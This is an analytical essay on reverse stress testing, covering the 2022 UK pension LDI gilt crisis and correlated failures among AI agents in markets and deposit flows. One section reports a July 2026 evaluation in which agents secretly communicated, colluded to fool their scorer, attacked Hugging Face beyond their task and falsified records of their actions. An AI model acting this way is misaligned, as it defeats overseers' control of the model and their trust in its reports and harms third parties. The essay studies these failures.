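LDI funds borrow mainly through repo, using their gilts as collateral, and many also use swaps that lose money when interest rates rise. If gilt prices fall, lenders demand more collateral and the fund's leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own capital, rises. In Hall's example, a 25% fall leaves the fund with £150 of gilts and £50 of capital, so its leverage goes from 2 to 3. The fund can then ask its pension schemes for money, sell gilts to repay debt, or wait and risk having to sell everything later.

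### The crisis day by day

On Friday 23 September 2022, the government announced large tax cuts without the usual independent forecast. Cunliffe (2022), a letter to Parliament from the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, describes the events around that date.

| Date | Long-dated gilt yields | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 22 September | Up about 0.2 percentage points | The Bank of England announced its interest rate decision |
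| Friday 23 September | Up 0.3 points | LDI managers raised their first concerns |
| Monday 26 September | Up about 0.5 points | Managers warned of forced sales that implied at least £50 billion of gilts |
| Tuesday 27 September | Down 0.2 points, then up 0.67 by evening | Managers said several funds would probably owe more than they owned |
| Wednesday 28 September | Down more than 1 point | The Bank of England announced that it would buy gilts |

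From Friday morning to Tuesday evening, 30-year yields rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The largest one-day rise since 2000 had been 0.29 points, and the four-day rise was more than twice the previous record. Investors normally traded about £12 billion of long-dated gilts a day, so they could not have absorbed £50 billion of extra sales quickly.

*Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (Henning, Jurkatis and colleagues, 2023) reports that LDI funds and pension schemes faced about £66 billion of collateral calls between the government's announcement and the Bank of England's. They sold only about £6 billion of gilts, net of purchases, in that time. The Bank of England was more worried that funds would default on Wednesday. Their lenders would then probably sell the gilts they held as collateral, which would lower prices and push more funds into default.

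The Bank of England bought gilts on 13 trading days, ending on 14 October. At first it stood ready to buy £5 billion a day, but it bought only £3.7 billion in the first six days. It later extended the programme to inflation-linked gilts and bought £19.3 billion in all. *Risks from leverage* (Breeden, 2022) reported that LDI funds used the time to raise over £40 billion. Henning and colleagues estimate that funds and schemes sold £37 billion of gilts during the intervention, so most of the selling took place while the Bank stood ready to buy.

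### What officials and funds had already tested

In 2018, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) tested whether 103 insurers, pension funds, investment funds and hedge funds could meet collateral calls on interest rate derivatives, such as swaps. Bank of England (2018) gives the results for sudden interest rate rises of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 percentage point. The largest rise produced calls of about £16 billion, and some firms fell short by a total of £1.43 billion. The FPC concluded that there appeared to be "no major systemic vulnerability" from these calls.

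The report acknowledged that the test left out repo. Elsewhere it described how pension funds used repo to buy gilts and had borrowed more this way than any other group outside banking. In the 2022 crisis, repo accounted for around 80% of the £66 billion of calls, or about £53 billion. That leaves about £13 billion for derivatives, not far from the 2018 estimate. The two figures cover different firms and different rises in rates, but they suggest that leaving out repo mattered more than choosing too small a shock. If the FPC had tested a rise of 1.6 points on derivatives alone, it would have found roughly £26 billion of calls, much less than half of the 2022 total.

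The FPC also assumed that firms would take no action to protect themselves, which it called "very conservative". The assumption was conservative for a single firm, which can reduce its future calls by selling gilts to repay debt. But those sales lower the price for everyone else, so including them could have worsened the result for the whole market.

The Pensions Regulator, which oversees workplace pension schemes, followed up in 2019 by surveying 137 of the 400 largest defined benefit schemes. According to Chief Investment Officer's *Riskier Pension Investments Have UK Watchdog Group on Alert*, 45% of schemes had increased their leverage over the previous five years. An official saw potential for concentrations of risk "within individual plans". The Work and Pensions Committee's *Defined benefit pensions with Liability Driven Investments* (2023) later called this work a missed opportunity,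 because it covered large schemes while the worst problems were in funds used by small ones. The regulators also did not collect data regularly afterwards, so they did not see leverage grow.

In 2021 and 2022, the FPC continued to warn more generally that weaknesses in finance outside the banks could amplify shocks to markets (Wilkins, 2024). LDI managers had their own buffers of about 1.5 percentage points of yield before the crisis, according to The Pensions Regulator's *Market oversight* (2025).

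### Working back from one fund's failure

Consider a hypothetical LDI fund with £100 million of gilts, £33 million of its own capital and £67 million of debt. Its gilts have a duration of 20, which means that their price falls by about 20% for each percentage-point rise in yields. The fund fails when its losses use up its capital:

Yield rise = capital ÷ (gilts × duration) = 33 ÷ (100 × 20) = 1.65 percentage points

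The formula slightly exaggerates the danger, because each further rise in yields does less damage than the one before. A more exact calculation puts the threshold at about 2 points. Differences in leverage affect the threshold more than this correction does. Hall reports that pooled funds, which many small schemes share, usually had leverage of between 2 and 5. With the same duration, the simple formula puts the threshold at 2.5 points for a fund with leverage of 2 and 1 point for a fund with leverage of 5.

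A reverse stress test would take a few minutes to find the rise in yields that the funds could not survive, and nobody would have to predict a tax announcement. But managers already knew roughly how large that rise was, because they measured their buffers in points of yield. The test would add something only if it made them ask what could push yields up that far before they could raise more money.

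According to the 2018 report, 10-year swap rates had not risen by a full percentage point in a single week since at least 1990, and a rise of that size over a month was a 1-in-1,000 event. A manager who ranked scenarios by past frequency would have put a rise of 1.65 points in a few days near the bottom, and could have dropped it as implausible.

A pension scheme might have searched in the wrong direction. Suppose its trustees defined failure as being unable to afford the promised pensions. If the scheme had not fully hedged those promises, a fall in yields would bring it closer to failure by raising the cost of the promises more than the value of its assets. Higher yields would improve its solvency. *LASH risk and Interest Rates* (Alfaro, Bahaj and colleagues, 2024) explains that hedging against insolvency carries a risk of its own, because an institution may need cash for its hedge while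 its solvency is improving. Trustees would have found this danger only if they had also asked how the scheme could run out of ready cash or lose its hedge.

### Adding the other sellers

Some of the rise needed to reach the threshold of 1.65 points can come from other LDI funds rather than from outside events.

An LDI fund that wants to keep its leverage steady must sell more than it lost, like the bank that had to sell £19 billion of assets after losing £1 billion. If gilt prices fall by 5%, the hypothetical fund loses £5 million and has to sell about £10 million of gilts. In general, a fund with leverage L sells L − 1 pounds of gilts for every pound it loses.

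If funds like this hold gilts worth G in total, and each pound sold lowers the price by a fraction λ, then a price fall of p causes sales that lower the price by a further kp, where

k = λ(L − 1)G

If outside news lowers prices by p₀, the total fall is p = p₀ + kp, which gives

p = p₀ ÷ (1 − k)

Here k is the share of the total fall that the selling causes. With k at 0.5, selling doubles the effect of the news. Once k reaches 1, prices keep falling until other buyers arrive or the funds have nothing left to sell.

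A fund that doesn't sell while others do still fails when yields have risen by 1.65 points in total, but the news has to cause only 1.65 × (1 − k) points of that rise. If k is 0.5, news that raises yields by about 0.8 points is enough, which is less than the 1-point rise that officials had tested.

The manager knows L but has to estimate G and λ, and λ is likely to be higher in a crisis than on ordinary days. Hall shows that a market with leveraged funds can look stable after small price falls, when ordinary buyers easily absorb the sales, and then become unstable after a large fall.

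### How much the selling moved yields

Gilts fell partly because of the government's plans and partly because of forced sales, and the two effects are hard to separate. Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *Fire sales of safe assets*, compared pairs of gilts with very similar maturities in the same hour of trading. The tax plan should have affected both gilts in a pair about equally, but LDI funds had owned much more of one than the other before the crisis. At the worst point, the selling made the gilts that LDI funds favoured 6.87% cheaper. The gap had closed by the end of October, which suggests that the funds sold because they needed cash, not because they knew something about those gilts.

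On a gilt with a duration of 20, a discount of 6.87% corresponds to about 0.34 points of yield, or roughly a quarter of the 1.3-point rise. That share is probably too low, because the comparison leaves out any effect the selling had on gilts in general. Pinter and colleagues put the true share at half or more, but only from a back-of-the-envelope calculation. For the hypothetical fund, k would then be between 0.25 and 0.5 or a little higher, and the fatal outside shock between about 1.2 and 0.8 points.

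Yields also fell by more than a percentage point on the day the Bank of England promised to buy government bonds, while the tax plan was still in place. This fits the idea that fear of forced selling had pushed yields up, but the promise of a large new buyer would have lowered them anyway.

Hedge funds may have made the shortage of buyers worse. Many had made large profits by betting on rising yields and could have afforded to buy, but Pinter and colleagues find signs that they waited for prices to reach the bottom. An LDI fund could not have learned of such plans from its own records.

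### Money that arrived too late

The pension schemes behind the LDI funds had plenty of assets. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) describes a scheme with £100 that puts £30 into an LDI fund, which borrows £120 and buys £150 of gilts. If gilts fall by 20%, the fund has £120 of gilts and £120 of debt, so its capital is gone. The scheme still has £70 elsewhere, but the fund's lenders cannot claim it, and trustees may have to approve a transfer to the fund. UK life insurers held similar assets but kept their debts on their own balance sheets, which may explain why they came under less strain.

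The delay was longest in pooled funds, which made up only 10–15% of the LDI market. Breeden reports that their investors typically had a week, and sometimes two, to send more money. Yields were rising by about 0.43 percentage points a day, so the hypothetical fund would have used up its capital in just under four trading days, before even a one-week deadline.

Each pension scheme in a pooled fund also had reasons to delay or withhold payment. A fund typically had more than 20 schemes in it, and a scheme might wait to see whether the others paid first. It could not lose more than it had already invested, so it might also decide to let the fund fail.

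A fund manager could have found this weakness without knowing anything about other firms, because the payment deadline and the size of the buffer were both part of the manager's own arrangements. A reverse stress test of how the fund could lose its capital within five days would have involved comparing the two.

### What kind of unforeseen failure it was

| Element | What people knew beforehand | Kind of unforeseen failure |
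|---|---|---|
| Yields rose 1.3 points in three trading days | Officials had tested a rise of 1 point | Underestimated size |
| Most collateral calls came from repo | The FPC had named repo calls but not calculated them | Unexamined combination |
| Funds' gilt sales raised yields and led to more calls | The FPC had described how forced sales depress prices | Unexamined combination and underestimated size |
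| Pooled funds could not raise money in time | Managers knew the deadlines | Unexamined combination |

Between them, the authorities had already thought of all these mechanisms. The FPC had written in 2018 that collateral calls could force firms to sell assets, depressing prices and causing losses for other institutions. It estimated how large the forced sales might be if firms sold only corporate bonds, but it did not examine how gilt sales would affect the funds that had borrowed against gilts.

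The mechanism may have been new to some of the people involved, though. The Work and Pensions Committee doubted that The Pensions Regulator had understood the "doom loop" in these products. The regulator's then chief executive accepted that it was fair to question how well smaller schemes had understood their investments. The trustees of a small scheme might have missed the danger in a reverse stress test, even though the Bank of England had already described it in print.

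### Too small a shock or too narrow a view

Cunliffe's letter to Parliament supports the first explanation, that everyone had tested too small a shock. He wrote that yields had moved much further than in the past, and so further than risk managers and regulators had probably allowed for. Other tests had also stopped at 1 percentage point. If every fund had held enough capital to survive a rise of 2.5 points, few would have needed to sell, and nobody would have had to study how the funds affected one another.

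Others would say that the firms and their regulators looked at each institution separately. If selling caused half of the 1.3-point rise in yields, the news alone would have raised them by only 0.65 points, well within the 1 point that officials had tested. Even if selling caused only a quarter of the rise, the news would account for about 1 point. On this view, the shock was so severe partly because all the funds had made the fixed-reaction assumption.

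The two explanations overlap. The four-day rise was more than twice the previous record, so even half of it would have been a record. The outside shock could therefore have been the largest since 2000 but still smaller than the one in the 2018 test. This makes the test's narrow scope the better explanation for its reassuring result, because a harsher test of derivatives alone would still have left out repo, small schemes and the effect of gilt sales on yields. A bigger buffer was still a sensible remedy, but deciding its size requires an estimate of k.

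Three firms made 70% of the LDI sector's gilt sales during the crisis, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper explores ‘anatomy’ of gilts crisis*, which weakens the claim that no single firm could have seen the problem. If these were managers that each ran many funds, any of them could have added up what its own funds would sell after a 1-point rise in yields and compared the total with normal trading. It would not have had its competitors' figures, but it would have seen much more of the total sales than any of the ten banks that sold the same bond.

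### The 250 basis point standard

In March 2023, the FPC recommended that LDI funds should be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least about 250 basis points, or 2.5 percentage points. The Bank of England's *LDI minimum resilience* (2023) divides this into two parts:

- 170 basis points for a market-wide shock, which staff estimated as the worst five-day rise in 100 years for 30-year inflation-linked gilts
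- 80 basis points for the fund's own risks, so that it can keep operating after the shock while it raises more money

The hypothetical fund would need £50 million of capital for its £100 million of gilts, instead of £33 million. It could also hold gilts with a shorter duration. The average duration of LDI investments has fallen from about 20 years to 13, and at a duration of 13 years, £33 million would cover a rise in yields of 2.54 percentage points. By 2025, typical buffers could cover a rise of about 3 percentage points. The market had also shrunk from about £1.5 trillion to £0.7 trillion, so the same rise in yields would force fewer sales.

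The standard assumes that schemes can deliver money within five days, and slower ones are supposed to hold more in reserve. Some schemes may still find the deadline difficult to meet. The Pensions Regulator found that among 1,315 schemes that had not fully delegated these decisions, 331 had four or fewer people authorised to sign instructions, and 285 had not reviewed their list of signatories since 2021.

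It also assumes that the next shock will be no worse than the one in September 2022. Forced selling had already inflated that shock, so the figure includes some allowance for interaction. But the Bank of England cut the episode short, and nobody knows how far yields would have risen otherwise. Investors not covered by the standard could also amplify a shock. City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets* reported that hedge funds had borrowed about £100 billion against gilts, the most since monitoring began in 2017. Bank of England staff acknowledged that no single standard could guarantee resilience, and told funds to also consider longer stresses and uneven changes in yields.

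Faster payments may also move the selling to another market. By 2025, 85% of schemes with LDI investments had agreed in advance which assets to sell, most often bonds or diversified growth funds. The Pensions Regulator warned that many schemes could try to sell similar assets at once and fail to find buyers, as pension schemes did with corporate bonds in the Bank of England's 2024 exercise.

### How hindsight makes the search look easier

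The hypothetical fund has a duration of 20, leverage of 3 and slow investors because these turned out to matter in 2022. An analyst in 2021 would have had to choose them from many other features of the pension system, when 30-year yields were close to 1% and had been falling for two decades.

Even during the crisis, experts were slow to recognise it. In the Treasury Committee's *Re-appointment of Sir Dave Ramsden as Deputy Governor for Markets and Banking* (2022), Ramsden told MPs that the Bank of England saw nothing likely to trigger a major threat to financial stability on Monday 26 September until the last hour of trading, when sales by probably only one or two funds moved yields sharply. Bank staff had spoken to LDI managers the previous Friday and were watching the markets closely, so a part-time trustee is unlikely to have worked out the danger a year earlier.

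The 2018 report also contained many other warnings, including a comparison of risky corporate loans with US subprime mortgages and discussions of high debt in China and a possible crisis over Italian government bonds. The pages on pension funds stand out now because those funds later got into trouble. A reverse stress test in 2018 might well have included a sudden rise in gilt yields, but the board would have read about it alongside all the other risks, with a note that nothing like it had happened since at least 1990.

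## How groups of AI systems fail together

The sales that threatened UK pension funds in 2022 built up over several days, and the people making them worked for different firms. AI agents can act within seconds, and many may be copies of the same model. A reverse stress test of such agents would have to find failures that don't appear when each firm tests its own agent alone.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three basic failures. Agents that share a goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. The report also covers many conditions that make these failures more likely. Four mechanisms matter most for firms that use AI agents:

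- Shared error: agents built on the same model, or on similar ones, misread a situation in the same way.
- Reaction: one agent's action changes what the others see, and they respond to it.
- Unplanned communication: agents that should work separately find a way to exchange information.
- Shared supplier: many agents depend on one company's model or computers, so an outage or a faulty update reaches all of them.

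Shared errors and outages can start interaction failures, though they are not interaction failures in themselves. If ten trading agents misread the same news and sell a bond, its price falls, which gives other agents a real reason to sell.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Using models from different developers may not fully protect firms from shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong and counted how often they had picked the same wrong answer. In one set of results, covering 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen wrong answers at random. In another, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

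Models from the same company made more of the same mistakes. So did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A firm that buys the best model it can find is therefore likely to get one that makes the same mistakes as its competitors' models.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the employers had ranked people independently, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. An employer looking at its own rankings would have seen nothing unusual.

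Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. If n models have an average correlation of r between their errors, they carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Here r was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1 ÷ r, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and deliberately included many items that had divided them.

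Even a correct average correlation does not show how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer four questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case: wrong models | A, B | A, C | B, C | None |
| Second case: wrong models | A, B, C | A | B | C |

In both cases, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair of models shares one mistake, so the correlations are identical. But the three models never all fail on the same question in the first case, while in the second they all fail on a quarter of the questions.

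Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. The result rests on 17 problems, so a few mistakes in the answer key would matter.

The formula for the most likely shock uses a covariance matrix, which captures only relationships between pairs. If a computer searching backward for joint AI failures described the agents this way, it could make those failures look much rarer than they are.

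### Why a second developer may not help much

A bank might use one company's model to check another's. This works only if the second model notices the first one's mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that both accept the same false claim as

e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

where e₁ and e₂ are the models' chances of accepting a false claim, and r is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20% of false claims and r is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. But if the bank has to choose a slightly worse model to get that lower correlation, one that accepts 25% of false claims, the figure goes back up to 9.5%.

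Gorbett and colleagues found similar results in an experiment on 15 models that anyone can download, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate checker may therefore help a bank more than one from a different developer.

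All these studies used questions with known answers. A trading agent that sells in a falling market may not be making a mistake, so the studies cannot show how often such agents would sell together.

Suppose each of the ten banks that hold the same bond now lets an AI agent decide whether to sell £10 billion of it. At least nine must sell to ruin all ten banks. If each agent has a 5% chance of wrongly selling when misleading news appears, and the errors are independent, the chance that nine or more sell is about 1 in 54 billion. If all ten use the same model with the same instructions and data, the chance could be as high as 1 in 20. If they use ten different models, but one misleading story in 100 fools every model, the chance is still about 1 in 100. A backward search would have to find the kind of story that fools every model, because almost all the danger comes from such stories.

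### Language models as traders

Researchers have also put language models into experimental markets, with mixed results. The most reassuring results come from a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025). Hansen and Lee used language models to repeat a herding experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. Traders herd when they ignore their own information and follow the market.

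In the experiment, traders buy and sell an asset that starts at a price of 50. If there is news, the asset turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and chooses whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The AI agents did not herd in either version of the experiment. In the version where traders could not be sure there was any news, the AI agents followed their own signals in 97% of decisions, against 51% for the professionals. In the simpler version, the figures were 61% and 46%.

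The models avoided herding because they mostly overlooked what the other traders' actions revealed, which makes the result less reassuring. In slides from June 2026, Hansen and Lee (2026) describe a round in which the earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and passed once, taking the price to 62. The model calculated that the asset was worth 70 if its signal was good and 30 if it was bad, so it would buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. Taking the earlier trades into account, the asset was worth 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, so the model should have bought either way.

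When the researchers told the agents how to make the most profitable decisions, herding rose from 0% to 47% of decisions. A trading firm would probably give its agents similar guidance. Each firm would make more money, but the market could become less stable.

The agents also disagreed largely because the experiment gave them different signals. In a real market, many agents would read the same news, so agents that each followed their own information would all act alike. Hansen and Lee say they did not study the effects of many firms using the same model.

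*Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) describes an experiment in which 20 copies of one model traded with one another without knowing who the others were. The researchers repeated this with six models, and *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that prices usually stayed close to the asset's fundamental value, whereas people in such experiments often create bubbles. But the agents could calculate that value because they knew the expected dividends and the interest rate, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

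Other experiments are more worrying. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulated market of up to 1,000 AI investors in which optimism spread from agent to agent and produced self-fulfilling bubbles. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), Struski, Swistak and colleagues replaced people with AI agents in a classic auction where both buyers and sellers name prices. Prices settled more slowly than in human markets, or not at all. In the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker models from the same company.

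Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a fire sale, though it did not involve a market. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, people and language models played games that rewarded them either for choosing the same action as others or for choosing a different one. The models were extremely good at matching one another, but worse than people at staying different when that earned a higher reward. A bank that needs cash in a crisis does best by selling something that other banks are not selling. If its agent is bad at choosing differently, the bank could end up selling the same assets as other banks, even though everyone can see that doing so is costly.

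### When agents react to one another

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulates wealth management clients who take advice from agents built on a few models. The clients' combined orders move prices, and the agents feed the new prices into their next risk check, which can lead to more selling. The LDI funds, which had borrowed money, were caught in the same kind of loop, but these clients can be caught in it without borrowing because the shared models make them sell together.

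*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) comes close to a reverse stress test of this danger. It fed language models' recorded trading decisions into a simulated market and, starting from a crash as the outcome, looked for the number of agents at which correlated trading would cause one. A supervisor could compare that number with the number of similar agents that firms actually use, although the answer would depend on how well the simulated market represents real buyers.

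Reactions can also damage information. Hammond and colleagues had one language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then tested how well it could answer factual questions about the originals. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining correct answers, which a firm testing one agent might accept. A search for such failures would have to follow the information through the whole chain.

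There is much less evidence from real markets. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to one another. Hammond and colleagues note that later studies found these algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The algorithms were also much simpler than language models. None of the studies in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* recorded coordination between different firms' AI agents in a live market, so the evidence on language models trading against one another comes from simulation.

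The central banks' own project, *Project Logos* (2026), is also a simulation. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is working on it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. They plan to put AI portfolio managers into an artificial market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, to see what makes the AI managers' decisions more or less alike. According to a project poster, they also plan to study how stress amplifies the effects, and to produce a working prototype and a report. In June 2026, BIS listed the project as ongoing, with no results.

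### What happened in July 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Each was supposed to work alone. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared service and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

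The incident began when the test's designers mistakenly included some impossible tasks. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed that other agents were running, and began exchanging messages. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in. They soon shared the aim of fooling the program that scored them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

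The agents also divided up the work. One gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the group. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, although the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined the attack, despite recognising that it was outside their task.

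The agents spent much of their effort evading a check that did not exist. They believed that the scorer would examine how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not set it up to do so. Leveson's method is meant to find this kind of mistaken belief. An analyst who listed only the real safeguards would have missed the reason for much of the agents' behavior.

The agents also falsified some records of agents' actions, apparently as small tests. METR found such falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. If agents can change the records, investigators can no longer rely on the records to expose a wrong explanation.

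The investigation was limited to three people working at OpenAI for six days, and they relied on often unreliable AI models to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information, though METR did not think it had removed anything else important to the conclusions. The agents all worked for one company on similar tasks, so the case is weak evidence of how agents from competing banks would behave.

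### What people had described beforehand

Seventeen months earlier, Hammond and colleagues had published warnings that agents might collude, that a group might develop abilities or goals that none of its members had, and that agents working together might get around limits placed on each one. They recommended testing for collusion. But they called their discussion of group goals speculative and knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

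The earlier warnings covered the general idea that agents might collude, which is about as vague as saying that a bank's assets might fall. They did not mention impossible tasks, an imaginary check or agents that gave up their own chances for the group.

A backward search could have made the warning more specific. If OpenAI's staff had started from "agents we believe are isolated have worked together", they would have had to ask what the agents shared. A list of shared services, like a bank's list of the resources its payments rely on, would have included the one the agents used. METR understood that this service was not designed to stop its users from communicating. The agents' motive would have been harder to find, because it depended on impossible tasks that nobody had intended to set.

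OpenAI may also have had earlier evidence. METR notes that, by the company's own account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If anyone had noticed this by July, telling the people planning the evaluation would have helped them more than a new idea.

### What kind of unforeseen failure each mechanism produces

| Mechanism | What a backward search would have to find | Kind of unforeseen failure | Where the evidence comes from |
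|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Inputs that mislead most models at once | Mainly underestimated size | Tests of real models, but only simulated effects on markets |
| Reaction | The point at which agents' responses start to feed one another | Unexamined combination and underestimated size | Simulation for language models, real markets for older algorithms |
| Unplanned communication | Something the agents share and a reason to use it | Mainly an unexamined combination | A real incident at one company |
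| Shared supplier | Agents that would stop or change at the same time | Unexamined combination | Real outages of other software, but only simulation of AI agents selling together |

The agents' willingness to sacrifice their own results comes closest to being a mechanism no one had thought of. It was probably new to the people running the test, but people have long known that members of a group may do this, and researchers had already discussed goals that belong to a group of agents.

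Shared errors are harder to classify, because people can know the mechanism without knowing what will trigger it. When Hansen and Lee used green for good news and red for bad, their agents followed the signals in 99% of decisions. When they swapped the colours, this fell to 51%, and in another 25% of decisions the agents did the opposite of what both signals implied. A risk committee could list "our agents misread the data" as a possible failure without anticipating that a red label on good news could trigger it.

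A bank would be more likely to find such a trigger by running its agent thousands of times with small changes to the data. It might also be able to test its competitors' models, though it could never run such tests on their traders. If it knew which models its competitors used, it could replace part of the fixed-reaction assumption with an experiment. It would still have to guess what instructions the other banks had given their agents, and how much each agent could sell without a person's approval.

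## A backward search worked through for AI agents that move bank deposits

Bank customers can use AI agents too, for example to move money to accounts that pay more interest or out of a bank that looks weak. If enough customers did this, their agents could drain a bank within hours. The hypothetical case below starts from that failure and works back to the conditions that would produce it.

### From a 20% outflow to a condition

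Suppose a bank holds £100 billion of deposits. By selling assets and borrowing from the central bank, it can raise just under £20 billion in a day, so it fails if 20% of its deposits leave in one day. This 20% threshold allows for everything the bank could do to save itself, as the UK rules on reverse stress tests require.

Three quantities determine how much money customers' agents could take out:

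- a, the share of the bank's deposits that agents manage
- m, the share of that money managed by agents built on one particular model
- f, the fraction of that model's share that the agents move out in a day

The bank fails if

a × m × f ≥ 0.20

If agents manage 40% of deposits, half of that money depends on one model, and the agents on that model move all the money they manage, then 20% of deposits leave (0.40 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.20). In pounds, agents manage £40 billion, those on the one model manage £20 billion of this, and all £20 billion leaves.

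Other combinations reach the same limit:

| Deposits that agents manage | Share on one model needed if they move everything | Share needed if they move half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | Cannot reach the limit |
| 40% | 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 33% | 67% |
| 80% | 25% | 50% |

If agents manage less than 20% of the bank's deposits, they cannot cause the failure by themselves. The bank can therefore estimate when to start worrying. If agents managed 5% of its deposits today and the share doubled every year, it would reach 40% in three years.

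None of this depends on why the agents move the money, and the bank can reduce the danger without knowing the reason. It can hold more cash or persuade customers to limit how much an agent may transfer in a day. A daily limit of half of each balance would cut the outflow from 20% to 10%, but it might also give agents a reason to start sooner, because they would need two days to move a full balance.

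### What might set the agents off

The bank still needs some idea of the triggers to judge how likely the failure is.

| Trigger | Kind of unforeseen failure |
|---|---|
| A competitor offers a much better interest rate, and the agents switch within the hour | Underestimated size |
| The bank reports heavy losses, and the agents react before managers can reassure anyone | Underestimated size |
| The model mistakes news about another bank with a similar name for news about this one | Unexamined combination |
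| A cloud outage hides customers' balances, and the agents treat the missing data as a sign of trouble | Unexamined combination |
| An update makes the model more cautious about uninsured deposits just before the bank publishes poor results | Unexamined combination |
| Something nobody has thought of | Unconceived mechanism |

Bankers already know that savers move their money to earn more interest or avoid losses. With agents moving the money, bankers would be more likely to misjudge how fast deposits leave. A better interest rate elsewhere is a particularly difficult trigger because deposit insurance does not help. Insurance gives savers less reason to fear losing their money, but these agents are moving it to earn more interest, as their owners asked.

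The next three triggers combine familiar parts. Outages happen, and a cautious agent might move money when it lacks information, but a bank's outage planners may never meet the people who plan for withdrawals.

The last row has to stay vague because it stands for mechanisms nobody has thought of. The condition still covers any such mechanism that works by making one model's agents move deposits. This is an advantage over a list of causes, and it partly answers van Fraassen's objection that people can choose only among explanations they have thought of.

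It is only a partial answer, because someone had to think of a, m and f. An analyst doing this exercise in 2009 would probably have divided depositors into households and companies, or into insured and uninsured, and would have had no reason to ask which depositors used the same software. The analyst would have left a term out of the formula instead of overlooking a trigger.

### One bank, all banks and the models underneath

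Suppose the bank can tell which logins come from agents, and finds that they manage 40% of its deposits. Customers use five different apps, each with a fifth of that money. The bank treats each app as a separate model and calculates the largest possible outflow from one of them:

0.40 × 0.20 = 8%

This is well below 20%, so the bank excludes the scenario.

A supervisor that can see every bank might find that agents manage 40% of deposits at three banks of this size, so one faulty app could pull £8 billion out of each, or £24 billion in all. It could also see where the money would go. A deposit that leaves one bank usually arrives at another, so the banks that gain deposits could lend the money back if they trusted the banks losing them. But the supervisor would still count five apps and conclude that each bank could survive.

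Someone who also knows which models the apps use might discover that three of the five run on the same one. Then the calculation becomes

0.40 × 0.60 = 24%

and each of the three banks could fail. Data on more banks would not have corrected the mistake, because the supervisor's figures had the same gap as the bank's.

A tester who knows the model could also estimate f by experiment, showing the model thousands of invented news stories and recording how much money it moves. At 24%, the bank fails if the agents move more than about 83% of the balances they manage, so the tester would look for stories that lead them to move more than that. The result would still depend on what customers had told their agents to do.

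Perhaps no one currently has all this information. The bank knows the balances. The model's developer may know which apps use the model, but not how much money their customers keep at each bank. The FPC wants agents to be traceable, so that investigators can tell which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026). The FCA is planning a framework that covers agents' identity and the authority their owners give them, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Both would help a supervisor measure a, but might not reveal m, because an agent's name need not identify the model it runs on.

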